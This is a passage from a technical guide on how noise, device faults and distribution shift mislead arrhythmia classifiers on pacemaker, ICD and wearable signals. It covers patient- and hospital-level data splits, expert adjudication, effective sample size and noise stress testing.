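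An atrial lead also picks up a weak copy of the ventricular beat, the far-field R wave. If the device counts it, the atrial rate appears to double and the device stores a false atrial high-rate episode. *Enhanced detection of atrial tachyarrhythmias with pacing devices* cites such incorrect detections in up to 26% of patients with standard programming. Physicians can lower the atrial sensitivity or make the device ignore the atrial channel for longer after each ventricular beat, but either change can hide true atrial fibrillation. According to *Use of an Atrial Lead with Very Short Tip-To-Ring Spacing Avoids Oversensing*, the far-field wave differs in size and shape from a true atrial wave and follows ventricular beats of the same type after a constant delay. A network that receives only the atrial channel cannot measure that delay.

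The list should also include genuine early beats, which make the rhythm irregular and so resemble atrial fibrillation. Because of them, a classifier can pass every noise test and still send a clinic many false alarms. In *Accuracy of atrial fibrillation detection by an insertable cardiac monitor*, early beats caused 11 of 23 false detections, P-wave oversensing caused another 11, and noise caused only one. *High Specificity Wearable Device With Photoplethysmography and Six-Lead Electrocardiography* cites a study in which 201 of 440 transmissions from patients under surveillance for atrial fibrillation were false positives, with early beats the most common cause.

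### Muscles, breathing and posture

Muscle activity adds a fast, irregular ripple that grows and fades with effort and is usually much smaller than an R wave. An ICD can mistake it for ventricular fibrillation, which is also fast, irregular and often small. The error is more likely during slow or paced rhythms because the ICD's sensing threshold has more time to fall between beats.

*Inappropriate Shock Delivered By Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* describes a patient whose chest muscles triggered a shock although the lead was intact. It also cites patients in whom deep breathing or straining triggered a shock. Signals from the diaphragm mainly affect leads with "integrated" sensing, which measure between the tip and the large shock coil instead of between the tip and a small ring near it. In one series the case report cites, lowering the maximum sensitivity prevented further false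 detections in 90% of cases.

Muscle noise can also hide a real arrhythmia. *Failure of Ventricular Fibrillation Sensing During Subcutaneous Implantable Defibrillator Testing* (Saad, Ranganathan and Singh, 2024) describes a 66-year-old man whose device was tested without giving him a muscle relaxant. His diaphragm stayed contracted, and the resulting noise kept the device from delivering therapy. A test set that adds muscle noise only to normal rhythms would miss this failure.

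Breathing moves the baseline slowly up and down and changes the height of the R wave as the heart shifts relative to the electrodes. A change of posture can do the same within a second. These effects matter most when the R wave is already small. Chery, Jackson and Thomas (2020), in *Letter to the Editor*, describe a 42-year-old woman with a subcutaneous ICD who received a shock from muscle oversensing. A heart-valve procedure had changed her QRS shape, her R wave had become smaller and her posture had changed. Without these changes, muscle noise might not have caused the shock.

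### Faults in leads, contacts and amplifiers

A fractured conductor typically produces bursts of sharp spikes, often when the patient moves, with clean signal in between. Many of the intervals between spikes are too short to be heartbeats, because heart muscle needs time to recover before it can activate again. Makers use these short intervals in their lead alerts. The criteria in Frutos, Pedrote and colleagues (2010), *T-wave Oversensing with Inappropriate Therapy in Remote Monitoring*, include ventricular intervals under 130 milliseconds and an electrical resistance (impedance) outside the normal range. Devices measure impedance daily with a pulse too weak to pace the heart. A very low value may point to damaged insulation, according to *Patient Alerting Features in Implantable Defibrillators*.

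An ICD can also detect noise by comparing two signals. A fault in the sensing conductor puts noise on the near-field electrogram, but the far-field electrogram, which the ICD records through other conductors, still shows normal beats. *Performance of an ICD algorithm to detect lead noise* evaluates a rule that withholds therapy unless the far-field signal confirms the fast rhythm. In Abbott's version, however, placing the programmer's wand over the implant by default switches the rule to a passive mode that still detects the noise but no longer withholds the shock.

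A shock delivered in response to noise can start real fibrillation, so one episode may contain both. *When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!* (Fontoura, Silvestrini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case in a 19-year-old. A classifier that assigns one label to the whole episode cannot label both parts correctly.

Poor contact usually shrinks or flattens the signal. In implanted heart monitors, poor R-wave sensing can cause false detections of pauses and, by disturbing the measured intervals, of atrial fibrillation (Grigoriou, Lamprou and colleagues, 2026, *Atrial Fibrillation Burden*). Air around a newly implanted lead also reduces R-wave amplitude. Boersma and colleagues cite cases in which the amplitude had recovered by the next day, so recordings from the day of the operation may not represent later ones.

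A saturated amplifier has reached the largest voltage it can represent, so the waveform becomes a flat-topped block or a line at the edge of the range. *Sense-B-noise* (2022) describes six patients with subcutaneous ICDs who received shocks after intermittent saturation combined with shrunken QRS complexes. The artefacts disappeared after the shock, so a later examination of the device could have found nothing wrong. The stored episode is therefore the most valuable evidence of the fault.

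### Interference from the surroundings

Mains leakage adds a regular wave at 50 or 60 cycles a second. An ICD ignores its input briefly after each detection (for 120 milliseconds in the Medtronic devices), so it does not count every cycle. But it can register a new beat almost as soon as that period ends, which gives an apparent rate of more than 400 beats per minute. The interference can also make a pacemaker withhold its pulses.

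Oversensing caused by interference is uncommon. Among 2,940 ICD patients at one hospital, it occurred 145 times in 7,772 patient-years, or 1.87 episodes per 100 patient-years. The rate for episodes that were, or could have become, clinically significant was 0.27 per 100 patient-years. Two thirds of the episodes happened in a hospital, where patients are exposed to equipment they rarely encounter at home. Surgical cautery, for example, produces strong bursts of interference whenever the surgeon applies current, and can saturate the device's amplifier.

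Electrical interference outside hospital comes from varied sources. Marbach, Yeo and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple inappropriate implantable cardiac defibrillator therapies in rapid succession*, traced one man's inappropriate therapies first to a nerve stimulator for pain relief and then to a faulty electrical outlet. *Electromagnetic Interference from Swimming Pool Generator Current Causing Inappropriate ICD Discharges* describes shocks set off by stray current in a swimming pool. In March 2026, Costantino, Campoli and colleagues reported shocks during a physiotherapy treatment that passes electric current through tissue. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such interference occurs.

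Some well-known sources of interference deserve less test time. The risk from mobile phones and smartwatches is low, according to Cardiac Rhythm News' *Mobile phones and smartwatches pose little risk of CIED interference*, although an iPhone 6 close to an implant could disturb its data link. The observational study *Patients with pacemakers or defibrillators do not need to worry about e-Cars* also reports a low risk from electric cars. Induction cookers and industrial induction heaters produce strong alternating magnetic fields, so their effect depends mainly on distance and on the current they induce in the lead.

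A static magnet typically suspends an ICD's treatment of fast rhythms and makes a pacemaker pace at a fixed rate, whatever the heart is doing, but it does not add noise of this kind. In one group of ICD patients, suspected environmental sources suspended treatment at a rate of 6.9% per patient per year. The unusual input for a network is a pacemaker's fixed-rate pulses on top of the patient's own beats.

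A second implant can be a stronger source of noise than any equipment in the room. *Safety and Performance of the Subcutaneous Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Detection Algorithm INSIGHTTM* tested a subcutaneous ICD's algorithm in pacemaker patients. In 21.6% of them, at least one sensing direction would have led to a false detection of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation during pacing, but there were no false detections during the patients' own rhythm. Most of the false detections occurred with unipolar pacing, which uses the pacemaker's case as an electrode and so spreads the pulse across the chest.

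### Movement in wearables

Movement is the main source of noise on a watch. It changes the pressure between the sensor and the skin and shifts blood in the wrist, and either effect can be larger than the pulse. Gestures and typing produce peaks at irregular times, which resemble atrial fibrillation, while walking and running produce regular peaks, which can hide it. If a runner takes 160 steps a minute, the PPG may show a steady rate of 160 even while the pulse is irregular.

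A watch that senses the pulse can also miss early beats that an ECG would show. The ventricles have had little time to fill before an early beat, so they eject less blood and the pulse may not reach the wrist. The watch then registers a long gap instead of an extra beat. Grigoriou and colleagues list motion, early beats, skin pigmentation and intermittent recording among the causes of both false and missed detections. An ECG taken on the watch does not depend on the pulse reaching the wrist, but it adds muscle noise from both arms and poor contact at the fingertip.

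### Changes over months and years

Electrode spacing and position determine which signals reach the device. *Intermittent ventricular pacing suppression owing to P-wave oversensing with automatic sensitivity adjustment* describes a pacemaker patient whose ventricular lead had 30 mm between tip and ring, with the ring close to the atrium. P waves of 0.6 to 1.0 mV reached the ventricular channel, where the automatic threshold had fallen to about 0.9 mV. Neither the wide spacing nor the automatic threshold would necessarily have caused oversensing alone.

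A change in sampling rate can change the apparent heart rate. At 75 beats per minute, a signal sampled at 250 Hz has 200 samples between beats, while one sampled at 125 Hz has only 100. If a network trained at 250 Hz is given the 125 Hz signal without resampling, the rhythm appears to be 150 beats per minute. Resampling corrects the timing but doesn't restore the fine detail that the slower device never recorded. Slow sampling can also change the apparent frequency of interference. At a sampling rate of 125 Hz, a 120 Hz hum that gets past the input filter looks like a 5 Hz wave, or 300 cycles per minute, which is a plausible rate for a dangerous ventricular arrhythmia.

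Filters alter the shape of every beat. Among patients with subcutaneous ICDs, 4.3% had inappropriate shocks with the additional SMART Pass filter on, against 9.7% with it off. If a network were trained on signals recorded without SMART Pass, the slow waves in its input would be smaller once the filter was switched on.

Makers also differ in when the detector ignores its input. In *Development of ventricular fibrillation after implantation of a biventricular implantable cardioverter defibrillator*, a Biotronik device ignored its input for 300 milliseconds after each paced beat, so it did not count the T waves that fell within that time. Once the patient's own beats took over, different rules applied and the device began to count T waves. A test that used only paced rhythm would have missed the problem. In the case of missed fibrillation from *Cardiac arrhythmia spot light*, a Boston Scientific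 device set to 1.5 mV failed and a Medtronic device set to 1.2 mV succeeded.

New firmware can change the input to a network even if the network itself is unchanged. The study of false detections in an implanted monitor also replayed some of the 23 episodes on the bench. The next generation's algorithm rejected 78% of the replayed episodes caused by early beats, and a different sensing setting removed 90% of those caused by P waves. If both rates held for all the episodes, between four and five false detections would remain, and noise would account for more than a fifth of them instead of 4%. A filter tuned to recognize early beats would then have far fewer false detections to remove.

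The patient also changes. Detectors reject T waves partly by their slower rise compared with R waves, but Francis (2010), in *T Wave Oversensing*, notes that potassium levels and poor blood supply to the heart can alter the T wave's slope. Antiarrhythmic drugs can widen the QRS complex and slow a ventricular tachycardia until it falls below the programmed rate limit. Aboud and Clair (2020), in *Lead Integrity Alert Triggered by T-wave Oversensing*, describe a man whose R wave shrank from 5.5 to 1.3 mV over eight years. His ICD began to count T waves and then raised an alert for a broken lead, although the lead was intact.

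Clinics' programming habits affect both how a device senses and which episodes it stores. A clinic that sets its lowest detection zone at 150 beats per minute collects many more episodes of exercise than one that starts at 200. Sensitivity settings also vary. In *Sensing and detection performance of the novel, small-diameter OmniaSecure defibrillation lead*, devices used the standard 0.3 mV in 69.3% of the successfully treated episodes, 0.45 mV in 21.9% and 0.6 mV in 8.7%. Physicians also reprogram devices because of errors, so even one patient's episodes may not be comparable over time. Strik and colleagues found that 34 of the 60 patients with T-wave oversensing had their settings changed.

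### How a network fails differently

Medtronic's rule against T-wave oversensing missed 4 of the 30 episodes it was applied to. Strik and colleagues could name conditions in which the rule does not work, including ventricular pacing and intervals below 140 milliseconds, but a neural network does not come with a list of such conditions.

A classifier may also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a team trained a network on the French episodes to separate T-wave oversensing from ventricular tachycardia. Every example of oversensing came from a Medtronic device, so the network could learn to identify oversensing by traces of Medtronic's filter. It would then probably misread a Boston Scientific recording with the same fault. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets would not expose this shortcut, because the shortcut would work equally well in both.

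Clinic habits can create the same kind of shortcut. If a hospital that specializes in failing leads supplies most of the lead-noise recordings, and exports them at an unusual length or voltage scale, the network can learn to recognize the export format instead of the noise. The team can check for this by training a second classifier to identify the maker or the hospital from stretches of normal rhythm. If it succeeds, the signal contains information about its source. The first network may not use that information, but the team has a reason to test it on makers and hospitals left out of training.

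A network can also give a confident answer to a signal unlike anything in its training set. A common last step converts the raw class scores z into values between 0 and 1 that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all classes j.

If the only classes are normal rhythm and ventricular fibrillation, the classifier has to label mains interference as one or the other. The probability it assigns to each class depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. A gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 88%. If a large artefact triples the values inside the network, the gap can grow to 6 and the probability to 99.8%, although the signal contains no more evidence of fibrillation than before. A high probability therefore does not show that the input resembled the training data. A threshold detector also gives wrong answers to mains interference, but it reports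 impossible intervals that a later rule can use to detect the problem.

### What amplitude rescaling removes

Many teams rescale every recording before training. They subtract its mean m from each sample x and divide by its standard deviation s:

x′ = (x − m) / s.

This stabilizes training and removes differences in amplification between devices, but it also removes the signal's absolute size. If every sample shrinks tenfold, so do m and s, and x′ stays the same. The network therefore cannot distinguish a ripple of 0.05 mV from one of 0.5 mV with the same shape.

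The consequences are worst when the heartbeats disappear. The R waves in Boersma and colleagues' registry averaged about 2.9 mV. If one such beat occurs per second, as a smooth peak lasting 80 milliseconds, and the background noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 mV, then s over ten seconds is about 0.56 mV. After rescaling, the R waves are about 5 units high and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.09. If the heart stops, only the noise remains, so s falls to 0.05 mV and the standard deviation of the rescaled noise rises to 1, about 11 times its earlier value. The network then receives fast, irregular activity at full scale, which it may classify as ventricular fibrillation even though the patient is in asystole.

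A large artefact causes the reverse problem. If the amplifier saturates at 20 mV for one of the ten seconds, s rises to about 6 mV and the R waves shrink from 5 units to half a unit. The network may then miss them and falsely detect a pause.

The team can instead divide all recordings from one type of device by the same constant, which corrects for amplification but keeps the differences in voltage. Or it can rescale each recording and give the network the scaling factor s as an additional input. Both options still need testing, because networks trained on unscaled voltages can react too strongly to small changes. Voltage alone also can't reliably identify fibrillation, since true fibrillation can have a low voltage and Aboud and Clair's patient had R waves of only 1.3 mV. A simple check is to multiply every test recording by 0.1. If no answer changes, the network is not using absolute voltage.

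### The inventory

The third column shows the main change each source causes, written in distribution-shift notation, where x is the signal and y is its correct label. Most sources cause more than one change.

| Source | Typical error | Main change | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T or P wave counted as a beat | False ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation; withheld pacing | P(x) | Recordings with tall T or P waves, at rest and during exercise, paced and unpaced |
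| Far-field R wave in the atrial channel | False atrial high-rate episode | P(x) | Atrial recordings checked against the ventricular channel |
| Early beats | False atrial fibrillation | P(x) | Sinus rhythm with frequent early beats, scored separately |
| Muscles, breathing, posture | False or hidden ventricular fibrillation | P(x) | Deep breathing, straining and changes of posture; muscle noise added to true fibrillation |
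| Lead fracture or insulation failure | False ventricular fibrillation | P(x) | Episodes from confirmed lead faults, including some that turn into real fibrillation |
| Poor contact | False pause | P(y given x), as more flat lines mean lost contact | A second recorder running at the same time |
| Amplifier saturation | False fibrillation or hidden beats | P(x) | Recordings clipped for part of their length |
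| Electromagnetic interference, second implant | False ventricular fibrillation; withheld pacing | P(x) | Mains, stimulator and pacing signals added at several strengths |
| Movement of a wearable | False or hidden atrial fibrillation | P(x) | Walking, running and typing, with a chest ECG as the reference |
| Electrodes, sampling rate, filters | Depends on the device | P(x given y) | The same patient recorded with both devices; one recording resampled and refiltered |
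| Firmware or device generation | More errors after an update | P(x) and P(y) among stored episodes | The same raw signals replayed through the old and new versions |
| Drugs and disease progression | Missed slow tachycardia; T waves counted as R waves shrink | P(x given y) | Repeated recordings from the same patients over several years |
| Programming habits | Good results in one clinic, poor results in another | P(x) and P(y) among stored episodes | Each clinic in turn left out of training |

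## Building test data that expose the changes

Each test in the inventory compares a classifier's results on familiar recordings with its results on recordings that differ in a known way. This comparison works only if the team controls which recordings the network learned from. Teams usually divide their data into a training set for fitting the network's weights, a validation set for choosing settings such as the number of layers, and a test set for the final measurement. How they divide the data affects what that measurement means.

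### Why a random split inflates results

The easiest way to make a test set is to shuffle all the episodes and set aside a fifth, but if patients contribute several episodes each, most test patients are also in the training set. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* illustrates the problem with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed separates these groups poorly, so a classifier tested on a person it has not trained on is right about half the time. If each person supplies ten recordings and the training and test sets both include some from everyone, the classifier scores 100% just by matching each speed to a person.

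Heart signals make this matching easy. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* describes data from wearables and phones as "digital fingerprints", because models can often identify the wearer from them. Suppose a patient with a cracked lead transmits 20 noise episodes. A random split puts about 16 in the training set and four in the test set, and the network can recognize those four by the shape of the patient's normal beats between the bursts of noise.

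In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of splitting a public database of 48 ECG recordings into training and test data, using the same network design for both. When they split the beats at random, the network detected 90.0% of early beats from above the ventricles and 87.5% of fusion beats, in which a normal and a ventricular beat merge. When they kept each patient on one side of the split, it detected 9.7% and 0.5%. Having the same patients in both training and test data probably explains most of the gap, but may not explain all of it, because the two splits also test different beats.

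Overall accuracy can hide a collapse like this because most beats are normal. *TransECG-SSL* (2026) calculates that a classifier that labelled every beat normal would be 85 to 89% accurate on three ECG test sets, but its average sensitivity across the classes would be no better than chance. Results for each class are therefore essential.

Cutting recordings into windows can create another leak between training and test data. *Transformer-Based NSVT Detection with Onset and Offset Identification* uses four-second windows that overlap by half, so neighbouring windows share two seconds of signal. If a team split these windows at random, the same two seconds could end up in both the training and test sets. The team should assign patients to sets before cutting the recordings.

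### What to hold out

| Kept out of training | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Patients | Performance on new patients at the same hospitals, with the same devices |
| A hospital | Performance under another clinic's programming habits, patient mix and export format |
| A device model | Performance with other electrodes, filters or sampling rates |
| The most recent years | Performance after firmware updates and changes in practice |

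Software can enforce the split by patient. The pipeline in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) stops if a patient identifier appears in more than one fold (one of the parts the data is divided into). But one of the public ECG collections it uses has no patient identifiers, so the study treated every recording in that collection as a separate patient and checked the Wolff-Parkinson-White recordings for near-duplicates. The paper acknowledges that two recordings of the same patient made years apart could pass this check. An implant's serial number is a poor substitute for a patient identifier because a patient whose device is replaced gets a new number.

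Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested how much is gained by holding out whole hospitals. They assembled 103,438 ECGs from five sources, each a hospital or group of hospitals. They trained a model on four sources, used cross-validation to predict how well it would do on the fifth, and compared the prediction with the actual result. In cross-validation, each fold of the data serves once as the test set while the others train the model. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

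Cross-validation with random folds overestimated the residual network's AUC by 0.11 on average. When each fold contained all the data from one source, the average error was below 0.01. The individual errors still had a standard deviation of about 0.14, so holding out one hospital gives an unbiased but very imprecise estimate of how the model will perform at another.

Leinonen and colleagues also checked for possible shortcuts by training a network to classify ECGs by source. It was right 96.9% of the time, whereas always guessing the largest source would have been right 42.4% of the time.

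To split the data by device or date, the team needs to store the device model, lead model, firmware version, programmed settings and date with every episode. New models and firmware tend to arrive together, so a drop in performance on recent data could have several causes. Comparing old and new devices within the same year at the same hospital separates some of these causes. All of a patient's episodes still have to go on the same side of the split, even if they span the cut-off date.

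*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that developers who repeatedly adjust a model after seeing its test results end up fitting it to the test patients, even if the data are split correctly and the model never trains on those patients. It recommends isolating a large test set from the start, or repeating the study on new data under a plan registered in advance.

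### Who decides the correct answer

Experts usually determine the correct answer for stored episodes. In a sound procedure, two experts label each episode without knowing the network's answer or each other's, and a third settles disagreements. This process is called adjudication.

A single reader is often not accurate enough to label a test set. When the remote-monitoring team at Bordeaux University Hospital sorted transmitted episodes into noise and real ventricular signals, it had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% for noise. If readers with these error rates labelled a test set of 121 noise episodes and 2,722 real tachycardias, they would correctly label about 115 of the noise episodes but also label about 27 tachycardias as noise. Nearly a fifth of the episodes labelled noise would be tachycardia, and a perfect network would appear to have a sensitivity of only 81% for noise.

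The experts also need a rule for mixed episodes, and the network's input must include the information that rule requires. In *Accurate machine learning classification of atrial high rate events*, an early study by the Bordeaux group, a network often mistook oversensing for atrial tachycardia or fibrillation. In 47.8% of these errors, the atrial rate was above 150 beats per minute, but not fast enough to trigger the device under its programmed settings. The network received the atrial electrogram without those settings, so it could not apply the distinction.

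Some episodes remain unresolved even after expert review. Five nurse scientists annotated 22,325 ventricular tachycardia alarms from intensive care and could not settle 3,870 of them (17%) after three rounds. The unresolved alarms came from only 17 patients, and ventricular pacing complicated about 86% of these alarms. Dropping them would have made the test set easier, mainly by removing patients with pacemakers. It is better to keep such cases as a separate group and report how the classifier labels them.

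### Telling noise from ventricular tachycardia

The Bordeaux group's earlier work shows how much depends on these details. Gassa, Sacristan and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmark of deep learning algorithms for the automatic screening in electrocardiograms*, compared four networks on 10,471 recordings that pacemakers and ICDs had transmitted as short ventricular tachycardias. About 5% were actually noise, which can be the first sign of a failing lead. The researchers ranked the networks by the F2 score, which gives sensitivity (Se) more weight than positive predictive value (PPV):

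F2 = 5 × PPV × Se / (4 × PPV + Se).

| Network's input | Noise missed, of 121 | False noise, of 2,722 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-frequency map, simple network | 9 | 17 | 0.914 |
| Picture of the trace | 13 | 4 | 0.906 |
| Time-frequency map, deeper network | 17 | 14 | 0.863 |
| Raw signal | 30 | 0 | 0.791 |

The image-based network made the fewest errors overall but ranked second because it missed more noise. The raw-signal network made no errors on its training set but missed a quarter of the noise in the test set.

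Gassa and colleagues describe the split only as random. They report 328 test patients in the text but 246 in the table. The three sets add up to the study's 805 patients if the test set has 246, as they should if no patient appears twice, while 328 would give at least 82 patients too many. The split was therefore probably by patient, but the paper should have said so.

In 2023 the group published its comparison of the four networks with the hospital's monitoring team, which scored an F2 of 0.932. Only the raw-signal network's labels differed significantly from the team's. The 544 noise recordings came from just 87 devices, all made by Boston Scientific, so the test could not show how well the networks would work with another maker's filters.

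### Five hospitals and one maker

The group then turned to atrial high-rate episodes, which a device stores when it counts too many beats in the atrium. For *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* (2026), van Krimpen, John and colleagues collected 15,021 of these episodes from Biotronik pacemakers and ICDs at five French hospitals. Two experts labelled each episode blind as true atrial tachycardia or fibrillation, noise, or far-field oversensing, and a third adjudicated. If an episode contained both a true arrhythmia and an artefact, it was labelled as the arrhythmia. The paper does not report how often the first two experts disagreed.

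The network's input was the last ten seconds of the atrial and ventricular electrograms. With both channels, it can in principle use the delay that identifies far-field R waves. The researchers first trained it to separate sinus rhythm from atrial arrhythmia, which gave it some useful weights before learning the rare classes.

The researchers ran a fourfold cross-validation on data from four hospitals. Bordeaux had two thirds of the episodes, so they split its patients into two groups, and they merged the small sets from Bayonne and Toulouse. They then trained four networks, each on three of the four groups, and tested each network on the group left out.

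Only two of the four folds therefore tested a network on hospitals absent from its training. In the other two, the training and test sets both included Bordeaux patients, but no patient was in both. Error rates were about 1.2% for the unseen hospitals and 3.2% in the Bordeaux folds, although unseen hospitals would be expected to be harder. Bordeaux's episodes may have been more difficult, and the networks in those folds also had about a fifth fewer episodes to train on. To isolate the effect of an unseen hospital, the researchers would have to test the same patients twice, with and without other patients from their hospital in the training set.

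They had also chosen the network's structure using data from all four hospitals, so the cleanest test uses data from a fifth hospital, Saint-Étienne, with 4,271 episodes from 116 patients. For this test, they averaged the four networks' class probabilities and took the class with the highest average.

The paper swaps the formulas for precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), but its tables use the standard definitions. At Saint-Étienne, the recall values for noise are all whole multiples of 1/24, which fits the standard definition because the number of true noise episodes is the same for every network. The precision values have denominators from 32 to 73, as expected if each network labelled a different number of episodes as noise.

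By the same arithmetic, the test set contained 4,235 true arrhythmias, 24 noise episodes and 12 episodes with far-field oversensing. The averaged model made 36 errors, the same number as a program that labelled every episode a true arrhythmia would have made.

The model did much better where its probability exceeded 95%. In this group of 3,925 episodes (91.9%), it made only two errors, both times labelling far-field oversensing as arrhythmia. It recognized all 3,905 true arrhythmias but misclassified two of the 20 false alarms. The upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate on false alarms is 28%, even if all 20 were independent. The overall error rate of less than 0.1% therefore shows mainly that the model recognizes true arrhythmias. The Saint-Étienne data contained too few false alarms to show how well the model removes them.

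A trial of a related network had the same weakness. *A residual network for sensitive detection of true atrial arrhythmia* (2026) reports F1 scores, which weight sensitivity and positive predictive value equally. The score for noise was 96.0% at a hospital left out of training but 73.7% during two weeks of clinical use. Only 12 noise episodes occurred in those two weeks, and the network must have recognized seven of them to get this score. A single patient with an unusual lead fault could account for the drop.

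The Saint-Étienne episodes run to 2025, while those from the other hospitals end in 2021. Testing separately on the later years would have helped check for changes over time, but the paper does not report results by year or device model.

### Counting patients as well as episodes

Six patients supplied 3,125 of the Saint-Étienne episodes, all of them true arrhythmias. If the model classifies these patients' episodes well, its per-episode score will be high regardless of how it performs on the other 110 patients.

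van Krimpen and colleagues therefore also calculated results per patient, pooling all the test sets. They drew patients at random, with replacement, took one random episode of each available class from each, and repeated this 1,000 times. The result estimates the chance that the model correctly classifies a random episode from a random patient. In the table below, the columns for episodes come from recalculating counts from the published percentages.

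| Class | Episodes | Sensitivity per episode | Patients | Sensitivity per patient (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True arrhythmia | 13,489 | 99.1% | 1,155 | 98.3% (97.5–99.1) |
| Noise | 1,349 | 90.0% | 160 | 91.0% (86.9–95.0) |
| Far-field oversensing | 183 | 68.9% | 30 | 57.1% (40.0–73.3) |

The result for noise hardly changes, but the miss rate for true arrhythmias rises from 0.9% to 1.7%. Sensitivity for far-field oversensing drops by 12 percentage points, which suggests that these episodes were easier to recognize in patients who had many of them. With only 30 patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 73%.

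The researchers consider a missed case of far-field oversensing fairly harmless, because clinics correct it by reprogramming the device and check episodes before prescribing anticoagulants. That argument depends on someone still checking the episodes. If a clinic lets the model confirm arrhythmias automatically, far-field oversensing is the error most likely to go undetected.

A team can also use only one recording per patient. *Artificial intelligence to detect noise events in remote monitoring data* reports that each of its 14,809 recordings came from a different patient. Even a collection that large contained only 205 noise events.

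### How many cases are enough

The 3/n limit from the earlier ICD example follows from a short calculation. If a classifier misses a share p of true events, the chance that it misses none of n independent events is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

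Repeated episodes from one patient weaken this limit because they are not independent. If each patient supplies m episodes and the classifier's errors on them have correlation r, the n episodes are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. When r is 0, a patient's episodes are no more alike than those of different patients. When r is 1, the classifier gets either all or none of a patient's episodes right, and each patient counts once.

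At Saint-Étienne, the model missed none of 3,905 true arrhythmias above the 95% threshold. If these episodes were independent, the upper limit for the miss rate would be 3/3,905, or 0.08%. If instead the 116 patients had supplied equal numbers of episodes, m would be about 34, and with r at 0.5, the 3,905 episodes would count as only 3,905/17.3, or about 225, independent ones. The upper limit would then rise to 1.3%.

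But the patients did not supply equal numbers. When m varies, the formula needs an average that weights each patient by their number of episodes, Σm²/Σm. If six patients supplied about 480 of the confident answers each and the other 110 supplied about nine each, that average is about 357.

| Assumption | Effective number, r = 0.1 | Upper limit | Effective number, r = 0.5 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
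| Equal numbers per patient | 915 | 0.3% | 225 | 1.3% |
| Six patients dominate | 107 | 2.8% | 22 | 14% |

In the worst case, the 3,905 episodes provide less information than one episode from each of the 116 patients would. The value of r is a guess here, because a test without misses can't show how misses cluster. A team should estimate r from errors made during development, or show results for several values.

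Counting patients avoids the guess. No patient at Saint-Étienne had a true arrhythmia that the model confidently labelled as something else. If all 116 patients had at least one confidently classified arrhythmia, the upper limit on the share of patients with such a miss is 3/116, or 2.6%. The limit applies to similar patients followed for about as long.

The formula also shows that collecting more episodes from the same people has limited value. As m grows, each patient's contribution approaches 1/r independent episodes, which is two if r is 0.5. The ICD maker in the earlier example, which needed roughly 700 independent events, would then need data from more than 350 patients, however many arrhythmias each had.

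## Adding noise on the bench and measuring the loss

Noise episodes are scarce even in large collections, and a clinic can't re-record the same heartbeats without the noise to see what it changed. The noise stress test solves both problems by adding recorded noise to clean ECGs. Moody, Muldrow and Mark introduced it in *A noise stress test for arrhythmia detectors* (1984), and researchers still use the same noise recordings. Experts label each ECG while it is clean, so the tester knows the correct answers even where the noise makes the trace unreadable. The classifier then analyses both versions, and the tester counts the errors that appear only in the noisy one.

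### Running the test

The *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, in the free online archive PhysioNet, holds half an hour each of baseline wander (slow drift), muscle noise and electrode-motion noise. The researchers recorded the noise from physically active volunteers, using standard ECG electrodes placed at points on the limbs where the heartbeat did not show in the signal. Electrode motion generally causes the most trouble because it can look like an early beat and simple filters can't easily remove it.

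A typical test, based on PhysioNet's *nst*, the manual for the program that mixes the signals, has these steps:

1. Choose labelled ECGs on which the classifier makes few or no errors while they are clean.
2. Choose a noise type and an SNR, and convert the noise to the ECG's sampling rate.
3. Leave the first five minutes clean so that an adaptive detector can adjust to the patient. Then alternate two minutes of added noise with two clean minutes, which show how quickly the classifier recovers.
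4. Run the classifier, and score the noisy and clean stretches separately.
5. Repeat with other SNRs, noise types and starting points in the noise recording.
6. Plot sensitivity and false detections per hour against SNR, with the clean result as a reference.

Scoring the noisy minutes separately matters because more than half of each half-hour recording stays clean. If sensitivity drops from 100% to 80% during the 13 noisy minutes, it is still about 91% for the whole recording.

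The most useful point on the curve is usually the lowest SNR at which the classifier still meets its acceptance limits. To predict false detections in use, the team also needs to know how much time the device spends at each noise level. Suppose a monitor makes 0.1 false detections per hour in almost clean conditions, one per hour at 12 dB and 20 per hour at 0 dB, and spends 95%, 4% and 1% of its time at those levels, respectively. The average is 0.095 + 0.04 + 0.2, or about 0.34 per hour, and about 60% of the false detections occur during the 1% of the time spent at 0 dB.

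### How researchers use the recordings now

The database also contains 12 ready-made noisy ECGs, at SNRs from 24 down to −6 dB. All 12 come from just two patients' ECGs and contain electrode-motion noise. They include 25,590 beats, but only 4,265 are distinct because each heartbeat appears at six noise levels.

Wolf, Rahlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *A reproducible benchmark of QRS detection algorithms across diverse ECG datasets*, ran 17 R-wave detectors on these recordings and on four other databases. The learned detectors, which they had trained on a single separate collection, performed better in heavy noise than traditional ones, but their results varied more from one database to another. A good noise curve therefore does not show that a network will work on another device.

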